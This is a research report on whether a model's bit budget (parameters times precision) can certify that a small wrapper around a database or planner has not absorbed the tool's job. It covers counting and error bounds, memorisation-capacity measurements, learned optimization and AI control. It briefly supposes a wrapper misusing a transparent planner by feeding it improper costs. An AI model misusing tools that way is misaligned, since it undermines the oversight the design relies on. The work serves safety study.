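# Can a parameter budget certify that a model has not internalized a capability?

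## The argument from size, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often connect one to ordinary software so that it can look up a record in a database, run a calculation or call a planning program. Some designs rely heavily on the software and keep the network small. This appeals to people concerned with AI safety because a competent programmer can read all of a database or planner, whereas people can so far only partly understand how the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network work together. They reason that if the network is too small to do the software's job, the software must be doing it, where somebody can check.

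That argument moves from a fact about size to a conclusion about where work takes place, and from there to a conclusion about oversight. Some of these steps are sound, but identifying them requires a concrete system and a few terms.

### A small model with a database and a planner

Suppose a parcel company runs an assistant with three components. A small language model takes questions from customers and dispatchers. A database holds one row for each of 50 million parcels, with the parcel's number, last depot and arrival time there. A planner, an ordinary program of a few hundred lines, takes a road map and the cost of using each road and finds the cheapest route between two depots. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model writes a database query and turns the returned row into a sentence. When a dispatcher wants a route, the model fills in the planner's input and passes back the result.

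A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter, commonly 16, and fewer when engineers compress a model. Multiplying the number of parameters by the precision gives the bit budget, B, which is the most information the weights can hold. If the company's model has 100 million parameters at 16 bits each, B is 1.6 billion bits, or 200 megabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, B falls to 400 million bits. Training may store less information than B allows, so researchers estimate the amount by experiment and report it as a measured capacity in bits per parameter.

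A tool is any program outside the weights that the model can call. A transparent tool is one whose code, data, inputs and outputs people can read and check. The database and the planner both qualify. A second language model that the first calls for advice would also be a tool, but people could not read it in the same way. Moving a memory outside the weights does not by itself make it readable either. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a small-memory language model, criticizes several earlier designs with external memory because people cannot inspect or edit that memory directly. The wrapper is the learned model that stands between the user and the tools. It writes every query and determines how every answer is used, so its name is a little misleading in suggesting something thin.

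Researchers have built systems much like the database half of this example. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), a small helper model first inserts a database lookup into the training text wherever a specific fact occurs. Training then excludes the returned facts from the loss, the error score it tries to lower, so the network isn't rewarded for memorising them. In use, the network queries the database. *Co-LMLM* keeps the editable store but drops the fixed relational format, and trains the network to retrieve and to predict text at the same time. Yu (2025), in *ExplicitLM*, describes a memory bank of about a million text entries that people can read and edit. Even this design keeps only part of its knowledge in readable form, dividing it into 20% frozen explicit facts and 80% learnable implicit patterns.

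In this report, a fact is an item that cannot be derived from other items, so a system has to store it. For example, it is a fact that parcel 40,117,302 reached the Leeds depot at 6:42, because all the other rows together do not imply it. A skill is a procedure that produces answers for many inputs, such as finding a route between any two depots on any map. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* draws a similar distinction, sending exact dates, places and names to the database and leaving in the weights the common knowledge that applies across many contexts. The two distinctions are not identical, since much common knowledge is factual, but both separate what a system must look up from what it can reuse.

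A model internalizes a tool's job when it becomes able to do that job with its weights alone. The parcel model would have internalized the database if it could say where a parcel is without a query, and the planner if it could produce good routes on its own. Developers sometimes want this. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, recommends writing stable and frequently used knowledge into the parameters to speed up answers and reduce reliance on external stores. A company with slow database calls therefore has a commercial reason to undo the separation that made the design look safe.

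### The four premises

With these terms the argument from size runs as follows.

1. The weights hold at most B bits.
2. The capability needs more than B bits.
3. So the tool does the work.
4. The tool is transparent, so people can inspect the work.

The third line is an interim conclusion, but it needs its own support and is easiest to treat as a premise. Each line needs a different kind of evidence.

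Arithmetic settles the first, because an engineer only has to multiply the parameter count by the precision, and no experiment could overturn the result. The engineer does need to check whether the system stores information anywhere besides the weights. An assistant that saves notes between conversations, or that carries a long hidden instruction, has storage that B leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), which concerned a model's inability to scheme against its overseers. DeepMind described the system as a base model plus a layer of human oversight. The review found this description too thin for a claim about deployment and drew up its own, with eleven components in four layers, including the gateway to the tools. It warns that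 an agent's surroundings can raise the whole system's effective awareness even where narrow tests of the model suggest little. A parameter count also leaves out what those surroundings add.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, because it covers every possible way of doing the task. It requires a lower bound, which is a proof that nothing under B bits could do the job. A large existing program does not establish this, since someone may write a shorter one, and neither does a series of small models that failed. For the parcel database, such a proof is feasible. If each row carries 100 bits that nothing else implies, the table contains 5 billion bits against a budget of 1.6 billion, and a counting argument shows that the weights cannot hold it all. For the planner, a proof looks much less likely. A textbook route-finding program that receives the map as input takes a few kilobytes,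 or tens of thousands of bits. That length does not show how compactly a neural network could hold the same procedure, but it gives no reason to think that 1.6 billion bits would be too few.

Even if the second premise holds, as it plausibly does for the database, the third does not follow from it alone. Showing that the weights cannot do all of a task does not show that the tool does it. In the example, the weights have room for up to about a third of the table, and if most customers ask about parcels sent in the past week, a third may cover nearly every question. The assistant could not have internalized the whole database, yet it would answer most questions from memory. Arithmetic cannot show whether this has happened in a particular model. Somebody has to examine how the trained system behaves, either by reading the logs to see whether queries precede answers or by switching the database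 off and counting what the model still gets right.

The fourth premise calls for an audit. People must be able to read the tool's code and data, they must actually do so, and what they read must include the part that matters. The wrapper is again a problem, because it writes the road costs into the planner's input, and the planner finds the lowest-cost route for whatever costs it receives. An inspector can therefore confirm that the planner worked perfectly even when nobody should have made the request. This is one way a small model can misuse a tool it could never replace.

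### Certificates and failed tests

Reasoning from size is appealing because it could provide a certificate, meaning an argument that rules out a capability for every possible setting of the weights. A budget of B bits allows at most 2^B settings, and a certificate covers all of them, including those that no training run has produced. When a model fails a test, the result applies only to that model's setting of the weights, and only for the prompts and scoring that the testers used.

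The difference matters in practice. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly or because it was trained to decline. The company, or someone who steals the weights, may also later train it further on route-planning examples. Any of these can make the test result misleading or outdated, but a sound certificate still holds, provided the parameter count and precision stay fixed. However, a single setting of the weights that performs the task refutes the certificate, even if ordinary training would never find that setting. A long record of failed tests can therefore be good evidence that this model, as trained, lacks the capability, but it can't prove that no setting of the weights would have it.

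*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides claims that rest on limited capability into control-based ones, such as switching off a tool or a network connection, and intrinsic ones, which rest on the system's own inability or on its refusals. It calls for supporting such claims with inspection of the mechanism or with adversarial validation, in which testers try to break the claim. A certificate from size would support an intrinsic claim without either. If it worked, it would be unusually valuable, because it would not depend on understanding the network or trusting the testers' ingenuity.

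### Where versions of the idea come from

None of the works below states all four premises. They supply parts of the argument but were written for different purposes, some of them unrelated to safety.

The oldest piece is a proposal by Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, where MDL stands for minimum description length. Drexler proposed having a very capable AI rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while still passing a broad set of learning tests. (Distillation now usually means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.) The compressed system would lose vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach again later, and detailed plans about the outside world. Drexler concluded that people could assume with high confidence that such learners lacked knowledge unrelated to their tests. This safety claim does rest on size, but compression would keep general learning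 ability, the most powerful skill, by design. Drexler expected the remaining knowledge to fall within fields such as mathematics and logic. He also wrote that these techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, because builders could combine narrow systems into one with unconstrained abilities.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might unintentionally produce a network that searches through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. They grant that a model's size sets "a hard limit on the complexity of the functions" it can represent, which is close to the first premise, but argue that limited size can make an internal planner more likely. Training favours compressed solutions because they get more performance out of the available capacity, and search is a compressed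 solution. In their example, writing down every turn of a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes takes little, so pressure towards short descriptions may yield a network that can solve any maze even though it trained on one.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy model of when training favors an internal search. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization power. Building an internal search of strength x uses f(x) bits, and the rest is divided among the N situations. The search adds x bits in every situation, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N + x in total. As N grows, the first term approaches zero and nearly all the optimization power in each situation comes from the internal search. A dispatcher's requests, with new depots and new road costs each time, are a case of large N.

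Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coding the optimization. Programmers write the search explicitly, for example as Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for exploring moves in games, and the learned part supplies only the objective. The stronger the explicit search, the less the network gains from learning its own. They offer this as a safety measure that might lessen the pressure to learn search, but their argument is theoretical and they ran no experiments. A network with less reason to learn planning may still learn it, so the remedy bears on the third premise but doesn't help with the second. The objective is also still learned, which is the paper's other main concern.

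A short passage in Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that pictures advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, comes closest to the third and fourth premises. Drexler writes that, under suitable optimization pressure, a system that trains with access to an efficient external resource "will not itself develop equivalent capabilities", and that people will be able to identify the resource whenever the system uses those capabilities. For the parcel assistant, this would mean that a model trained alongside a good planner never learns to plan, and that every plan involves a visible call to the planner. Drexler reasons that duplicating the resource would waste capacity, and that a training process that penalises the use of capacity will remove the waste. This is a prediction about what training tends to do, so it cannot certify that a model lacks a capability, and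 the passage reports no experiment. Drexler presents his control measures as options to explore and declines to call any of them necessary or sufficient.

Segerie and Gédéon's 2024 proposal, constructability, calls for AI systems that people can review line by line like ordinary software, with shallow neural networks allowed for narrow tasks where plain code falls short. Their prototype recognises a class of flower pictures by combining small detectors, one with 25 parameters for the flower head and two with 960 parameters each for leaves and stems. It reached 76% accuracy on a balanced set of images, compared with 92% for a single conventional network of about a thousand parameters. They base their safety claim on the networks' very narrow tasks and training data, which make them "unlikely to have learned anything more complex", rather than on their parameter counts. This claim is rightly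 hedged, because it is a judgement about what training teaches. They describe their case for safety as a bit weaker than their case for feasibility.

The best-known version of the design comes with no safety claim. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues for what he calls a cognitive core, a small model that keeps the ability to think and gives up most of its encyclopedic memory. His reasons are better generalization and efficiency. In a July 2024 post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, and that models would therefore have to grow before they could shrink, because large models would be needed to rewrite the data for small ones. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he wanted models to have less memory "so that they have to look things up", and guessed that a billion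 parameters might be enough. Patel asked why the core should not be far smaller, given how fast small models had improved. Karpathy said it might shrink a little further, but thought a model needs some basic knowledge in its weights or it would be looking things up all the time.

The exchange suggests that the second premise is hard to apply to skills, since two well-informed people guessing at the size of a reasoning core could not settle whether a billion parameters was too many. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that a small core would reason well. He suggests that reasoning may depend on the concrete examples through which a model learned it, or on broad abstractions that only large networks form. If he is right, small models will reason poorly, which would make a small wrapper safer but less useful. He makes no safety claim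 either.

*A Technique of Pure Reason*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed much the same design shortly before the phrase "cognitive core" caught on, and it includes a section on safety. The post expects the design to help with AI control (keeping AI systems in check whatever their aims) but does not say the same of alignment (giving them good aims). It argues that a very capable model that depends completely on outside software for its facts has to load them in readable form before it can use them. People could then see what the model is recalling, and this record would be much harder to fake than the written reasoning of current models, because the model needs the information to perform the task.

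This is a real argument for something like the fourth premise, at least for facts, but it assumes the dependence rather than deriving it from a parameter budget. The post says that nobody yet knows how to train a capable reasoner without also training a great memoriser. The design also makes only recall visible. It concentrates reasoning inside the weights and makes it stronger, so an observer who sees every fact the model fetched must still guess what the model did with them. The post also lists other language models, less clever but better informed, among the sources from which a pure reasoner might fetch its knowledge. An assistant built that way would have a readable record of its questions and the answers, but the answers would come from a second opaque network.

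## A proof that a model of limited size cannot store enough facts

The argument from size needs a proof that no setting of the weights within the bit budget could do the tool's job. For stored facts, such a proof exists and is only a few lines long. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, use it to compare models that memorise facts with models that look them up in a database. The proof compares the number of different models that a budget allows with the number of different tables those models would have to reproduce. It assumes nothing about how a network works inside or how it is trained.

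### Counting models and tables

A fact here consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a particular person, "birthplace" and "Germany". The names, the attributes and the values each attribute can take are fixed, and a table gives one value for every pair of name and attribute. Houliston and colleagues count a class of models as able to learn the task if, for every possible table, some setting of the weights lets the model answer every question about that table correctly.

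1. P parameters of b bits each make bP bits, so the weights have at most 2^(bP) different settings.
2. Each setting gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can match only one complete table.
3. The number of possible records for one person is the product of the numbers of values of the attributes. For N people, the number of possible tables is that product raised to the power N.
4. If every table has a setting that matches it, there must be at least as many settings as tables.

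Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides of the last step gives

P ≥ (N / b) × (log2 V1 + log2 V2 + ...),

where V1, V2 and so on are the numbers of possible values of the attributes. The base-2 logarithm of a number of options is the number of bits it takes to pick out one of them, so eight options take 3 bits. In plain terms, the weights must have at least as many bits as it takes to write out the table.

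The proof makes no assumptions about training, so the result holds for any training method, as a certificate requires. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how hard the table is to learn, and a model big enough to pass the test may still never learn it.

### A table of 100 million people

For their experiments, Houliston and colleagues invented biographies with four attributes: birthplace (7 possible values), date of birth (16,800), current address (213) and occupation (100). Specifying these takes about 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6 bits respectively, or 31.2 bits per person. A table of 100 million such people therefore takes about 3.1 billion bits, roughly 390 megabytes.

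The proof shows that a model with 100 million parameters at 16 bits each cannot store enough facts, because it has only 1.6 billion bits. It can't settle whether a model with a billion parameters at the same precision, which has 16 billion bits, stores enough.

To have enough bits for this table, a model needs about 195 million parameters at 16 bits each, or about 780 million at 4 bits each. Lowering the precision can therefore make a certificate possible where there was none. A model with 500 million parameters has 8 billion bits at 16-bit precision, which is more than enough in principle, but only 2 billion at 4-bit precision, which is too few to hold every possible table.

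### Allowing for wrong answers

To support a safety claim, a bound has to cover partial recall. A proof that rules out only perfect recall shows that the model must get at least one answer wrong, but a model that could answer nine questions in ten without the database would still have internalized most of it.

Suppose there are n facts, each with V equally likely values, and the model gets a fraction e of them wrong. Now imagine that somebody wants to rebuild the whole table from the model. They need a list of corrections, which has to mark the wrong answers and then give the right value for each. Marking them takes up to h(e) bits per fact, where h is the binary entropy,

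h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e).

This is the information in a yes-or-no answer that comes out "yes" with probability e. It is zero when e is zero and reaches its maximum of one bit when e is a half. Each wrong answer then has V − 1 possible replacements, which costs log2(V − 1) bits, or e log2(V − 1) when averaged over all the facts. The model and the corrections together must contain the full n log2 V bits, so the model alone must contain at least

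n [log2 V − h(e) − e log2(V − 1)] bits.

Engineers have long used this formula for data compression. Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, applies it to image recognition and states that it holds up to an error rate of 1 − 1/V. Above that rate no bits are required, because guessing does as well. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply it to a model that must answer questions about random facts from a memory of B bits. They also prove that suitable codes come arbitrarily close to the bound when the number of facts is large. A stronger bound therefore requires a further assumption about the model, such as how well training uses the available bits.

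For the four attributes the formula gives these minimum numbers of bits per person:

| Attribute | All answers right | 5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (7 values) | 2.81 | 2.39 | 0.51 |
| Date of birth (16,800 values) | 14.04 | 13.05 | 6.02 |
| Address (213 values) | 7.73 | 7.06 | 2.87 |
| Occupation (100 values) | 6.64 | 6.03 | 2.33 |
| Total | 31.22 | 28.53 | 11.73 |

The 100-million-parameter model has 16 bits per person. That is too few to get 95% of the values of each attribute right, but the bound does not rule out getting half of them right. If the errors are spread evenly, the model must get at least about 37% of the values wrong.

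A model can answer more questions with the same number of bits if its errors fall mostly on the attributes that take the most bits to store. Dates of birth take up nearly half of the table but account for only a quarter of the questions. A model that stored no dates of birth could store every birthplace and occupation in about 9.5 bits per person, and would have enough capacity left to get roughly nine addresses in ten right. It would answer about 73% of all questions correctly. The certificate for this model would be sound, but the model could still give the correct address for nearly everybody. Anyone who relies on such a certificate should calculate a separate bound for each attribute that matters.

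Bajić notes that when V is large, the formula is close to a simple rule that the bits per fact equal the accuracy times log2 V. The rule is useful for estimates but not for a certificate, because it overstates the bits needed and could wrongly rule out a model that can store the facts. For dates of birth at 50% accuracy, it gives 7 bits, while the exact formula requires only 6.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They added small sets of weights to the model and trained them on made-up facts with ten possible answers each. Errors on the training facts rose as the number of facts grew, and adding more trainable weights shifted the point at which errors rose. The result broadly fits the formula but doesn't test its numbers, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the size of these sets is only a stand-in for B.

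Both versions of the bound count only the bits needed to store the values, because the question supplies the name. A model that must also recognise names missing from the table needs more. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this recognition problem for the case where real entries are a tiny share of all plausible ones. Their theorem implies that a model which accepts every real name, and wrongly accepts a fraction f of invented ones, needs at least log2(1/f) bits per name. Holding false acceptances to 1% would take about 6.6 bits per person, or some 660 million bits for the whole table. The basic bound leaves these bits out, so it understates the storage such a model needs, which is the safe direction of error for a certificate.

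### Random tables and particular tables

The proof shows that a model with too few bits must fail on at least one table, but it doesn't identify which one. The company's table might be one that the model can match. If all 100 million people shared the same birthplace, date of birth, address and occupation, a very small network could answer every question. A designer who knew the table could also write it into the program that runs the network, and then the weights would not have to store anything.

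Random tables close this gap almost completely, provided the architecture is fixed before every value in the table is drawn at random. The 100-million-parameter model has at most 2^(1.6 billion) settings, while there are about 2^(3.1 billion) equally likely tables. The chance that any setting matches the table is therefore at most one in 2^(1.5 billion). Wang and colleagues also draw their facts at random, and describe the result as a baseline without any of the shortcuts that real knowledge offers.

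Real addresses are not assigned at random, however. For a real table, the relevant quantity is the information that the rest of the system doesn't already imply, and no method measures it directly. A compression program can show that a table contains less information than its size suggests, but a failure to shrink the table proves little, because the table may follow a pattern that the program doesn't detect. For example, a pseudorandom number generator and its starting value fit in a few kilobytes, yet the generator can fill a disk with digits that no standard compressor can shrink.

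So a certificate about real data depends partly on a judgement about where the data came from. For the parcel company, the exact minute a van reaches a depot probably depends on traffic and loading details that can't be inferred from the other columns, while the depot itself may be easy to guess from the destination. If the company wanted a more certain result, it could add random data, for example by giving each of its 50 million parcels a secret, random 100-bit code after the architecture was fixed. The counting proof would then apply to the codes with near certainty, but it would establish nothing new about the rest of each row.

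### Facts that imply one another

Houliston and colleagues tested how much patterns matter by building them into the biographies. For each person and attribute, they made the value depend on the person's family name with probability α and otherwise drew it independently. At α = 0 the facts were unrelated, and at α = 1 people in the same family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation. As α rose, models needed fewer parameters to recall 95% of the facts.

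Houliston and colleagues explain that correlations make many tables impossible or very unlikely, which reduces the number of tables the models must distinguish in the counting argument. A more careful theorem would assign probabilities to the tables and give the number of parameters needed to learn, say, the most likely 99%. They expect this number to still grow in proportion to the number of "effective facts", meaning the facts that remain after accounting for the correlations.

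The correction can overturn a certificate. Suppose the 100 million people fall into groups of ten who share a family name and, with it, birthplace, address and occupation. Those last three attributes take 17.2 bits per group, or 1.7 bits per person. Adding the date of birth brings the total to about 15.8 bits per person, or 1.58 billion bits. That is just within the model's budget, whereas the original total was twice the budget and so ruled the model out.

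Uneven frequencies alone have the same effect. Bajić shows that, at any given accuracy, V values take the most bits to store when they are all equally common. If half of all people had one of five common jobs and the other half were spread over the remaining 95, an occupation would take at most about 5.4 bits instead of 6.6.

Some facts also follow from others by a rule, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Wang and colleagues model this by letting one stored fact settle several questions, so a fixed memory can cover more questions. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, checked whether trained networks use such rules. They tested relations that hold in both directions, like "sibling", and relations that chain two others. From 360 facts upwards, networks could memorise tables of these relations at a smaller size than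 they needed for random tables.

The advantage appeared only after a thorough search over training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, the networks needed the same width (the number of values each layer passes to the next) for patterned tables as for random ones. A developer who trained a few models hastily could easily conclude that the data had no useful patterns, so anyone issuing a certificate has to assume that the model finds every pattern in the data.

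### Precision, wiring and parameters outside the count

The bound depends on the product of P and b. The number of parameters alone bounds nothing, as Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows with a formula that has a single adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

With the right α, this function reproduces any list of values as x runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, to an accuracy set by the constant τ. Boué uses it to draw animals, produce small colour pictures and play a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

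Boué first explains the trick with a simpler version, writing each value in the list as a string of τ binary digits, joining the strings end to end, and reading the result as one number between 0 and 1. Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left. Doubling it τ times and dropping the digits that have moved past the binary point therefore removes the first value and brings the second to the front. Repeating this retrieves the values one after another. The sine formula does the same thing with a smoother function.

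This construction does not compress the data. Storing a thousand 8-bit values takes an α with about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits. If α is cut off earlier, the later values turn into noise. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) makes the same criticism of an earlier one-parameter construction by Piantadosi, describing it as essentially a way of encoding a shape in a number with hundreds or thousands of decimal places. The table of 100 million people would also fit into one parameter, but that parameter would need about 940 million decimal digits.

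Real networks can use a milder form of the trick. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) construct networks that memorise N labelled points with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. They divide the points into groups, encode each group in very long whole numbers, and use many layers to unpack the digits. Each weight then needs about √N bits, so the total is still roughly N bits. They also prove that a network with fewer parameters than points needs such long weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) studies the type of network behind current language models, and likewise estimates a model's total bits by multiplying its number of parameters by the bits in each.

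Vardi and colleagues' count of possible networks includes a second term for the wiring, because a network's designer may choose which neurons to connect, and that choice can store information too. In a network of a million neurons, naming the two ends of one connection takes about 40 bits, on top of 16 for the weight. With 100 million freely placed connections, the ceiling rises from 1.6 billion bits to about 5.6 billion, which is too high to certify that the network cannot store the 3.1-billion-bit table. Standard language models have fixed wiring, so the term does not apply to them. It does apply when engineers prune a network by deleting connections after training. Measuring the stored file accounts for the wiring, since the file has to record which connections remain.

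A certificate must also count every parameter, including those that researchers often leave out. Basareh and colleagues found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so they describe capacity as growing exponentially with width. Their largest network memorised 49,920 random facts with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word or name the network can handle. Each fact took about 14 bits, or about 700,000 bits in total. Storing that much in 4,617 parameters would take more than 150 bits per parameter, but ordinary number formats use only 16 or 32.

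The counting proof still holds because the embedding table contained 99% of the network's parameters. Every name had its own row, so the table grew with the number of facts. The whole network stored about two bits per parameter, well within the limit. But many papers on scaling take the smaller count, which leaves out the embedding table, from a model's specification. Anyone who used that count here would have wrongly concluded that the network could not store these facts.

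### The sizes that trained models needed

Houliston and colleagues compared their bound with practice by training small transformers from scratch on the invented biographies. The networks had two layers and between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest network that could recall at least 95% of them from its weights, and averaged its size over ten runs. The required size grew linearly, with about 8.14 parameters for each fact plus a fixed 5,171. For networks trained to query a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

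The straight line agrees with the linear growth in the theorem, though its slope is much steeper than the minimum. A fact in these biographies averages 7.8 bits, so at 16 bits per parameter the proof requires only about half a parameter per fact. The trained networks used around 17 times as many. For small tables, the growth was slower than linear and looked more like a square root, which Houliston and colleagues do not explain. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because networks so far above the minimum can vary in how efficiently they use their parameters.

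The proof shows that the number of parameters sets a hard limit on memorisation. Houliston and colleagues take the experiment as confirming this limit, but it shows only that networks of certain sizes were sufficient under one training recipe. Smaller networks might suffice with a better recipe.

For the table of 100 million people, which contains 400 million facts, the proof rules out exact recall with fewer than about 195 million 16-bit parameters. If the experimental line continued to a table this large, a network trained in the same way would need about 3.3 billion parameters to reach 95% recall. A billion-parameter wrapper falls between these figures. The trend suggests that ordinary training would not store the whole table in it, but the trend comes from networks thousands of times smaller, and no theorem rules out finding weights that do better.

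## How many bits per parameter trained models store

The small networks that Houliston and colleagues trained stored a little under one bit per parameter. Since 2024, several groups have measured this rate more carefully, mostly with longer training. Their figures range from under one to almost four bits per parameter.

### Counting facts in invented biographies

The usual method comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote short biographies of invented people, trained language models from scratch only on these, and calculated how much of the biographies' information the weights must contain. Each person has a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun, which together take 47.6 bits to specify. The names carry information too, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data.

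Allen-Zhu and Li used the model's probabilities to capture partial knowledge that marking each answer right or wrong would miss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If it gives the correct value probability p, it still lacks −log2 p bits. A birth date in these biographies has 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits to specify. A model that gives the correct date a probability of one quarter lacks 2 bits and gets credit for the other 14.

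For N people and a model with P parameters, the measured capacity is

N × [(log2 160,000,000 − A) + (47.6 − B)] / P,

where A is the average number of bits the model lacks when it has to produce a name, and B is the average number it lacks for one person's values. A perfect model brings B down to zero. It can't do the same for A, because nothing in the text tells it whose biography comes next, so A never falls below log2 N. With 10 million people, each name is then worth 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, the weights must contain at least as many bits as this formula credits to them. A model with 8-bit parameters can therefore never score above 8.

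They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each person's facts appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Any model with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits in the data learned nearly all of it. Capacity per parameter barely changed when they varied the network's depth or width, the number of attributes or the length of the values. The result also held for the LLaMA and Mistral designs, and for networks without feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought facts were stored.

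At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The estimate is loose because it rests on their belief that some 20 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even so, a model of this size can store a great many facts, and it is small only compared with the largest models.

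### How training changes the figure

The 2-bit result depends on those 1,000 exposures. With 100, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages may expose a famous fact a million times and an obscure one once. Differences between designs also appeared at 100 exposures. LLaMA-style models stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2-style ones, and removing the feed-forward layers now reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5.

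Other material in the training data can matter far more. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million people, far too many for the model to learn. After 100 exposures to the remaining, useful biographies, the model had stored 20 times less about them than it did after 100 exposures without the junk. With more training, the shortfall against that same baseline shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

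Starting every useful biography with a special marker was a much easier fix. It reduced the 20-fold loss at 100 exposures to a twofold one, and eliminated the loss at 300 exposures. The network had the same number of parameters throughout, so a tester who took the first run's result as its capacity would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 20. Not all filler does this kind of harm, since the model lost no capacity when the other seven eighths of the training data repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people.

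Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of finished models to fewer bits. At 8 bits the models kept everything they had stored, including those already storing 2 bits per parameter. At 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. This result does not establish the most that 4-bit weights can hold, because the rounding was done after training with a single software package, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need low precision during training as well.

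Mixture-of-experts models divide some of their layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Developers often advertise the number of active parameters, meaning those in use at any one moment, which is much smaller than the total. A size limit on active parameters would miss most of the storage. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

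Finally, they checked that users could get the facts out. They trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is Anya's birthday?", and then asked about the other half. The models could recall nearly everything they had stored, and only models at the edge of their capacity lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. This depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When each person had one fixed text, the models stored almost as many bits and could complete the original sentences. But earlier work by the same two researchers had found that such models can answer almost no questions about what they have memorised. So a model can score near zero on a question-and-answer test even when its weights hold nearly the whole table.

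### Storing random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks on strings of random tokens instead of natural language. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Each string had 64 of them, drawn from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. Because the strings follow no pattern, a model can predict one better than chance only if its weights contain information about that particular string.

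A program can use a model's probabilities to compress text, and the measurement relies on this. The more probable the model makes a string, the shorter the compressed version. If a 704-bit string shrinks to 100 bits, the other 604 bits came from the weights. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole training set, then repeated this with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the capacity.

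In the comparison of precisions, their networks had between about 80,000 and 7 million parameters. Those trained in a 16-bit format stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual networks ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Training in a 32-bit format raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83, so the networks evidently did not use most of the added bits for storage. Few people noticed the 3.51 figure because the paper's summary gives 3.6.

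When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data outgrew their capacity. After that, they memorised less about each passage and learned patterns shared by many passages. A wrapper has to handle ordinary language as well as any table it might memorise, so it probably has less room for the table than its capacity for random strings suggests.

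### Why the two figures differ

Part of the gap comes from what each test counts. The biography test counts only the names and values, but the network also has to learn the sentences around them. Each attribute came in 50 different wordings, and the network must connect a name to the right value in any of them. For a random string, the network only has to continue the string in its original order.

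The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues ran a million training steps of 2,048 strings each. If the dataset were just large enough to fill their biggest network in that comparison, which had 6.9 million parameters, training would have used each string more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

Neither explanation is enough to account for the newest measurement. Basareh and colleagues trained networks on facts without sentences. The network reads one token for the subject and one for the relation, and has to produce one token for the answer. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched widely for good training settings. Their networks still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest tables, with every parameter counted, and the figure showed signs of levelling off. On the smaller tables it was between 0.72 and 1.80.

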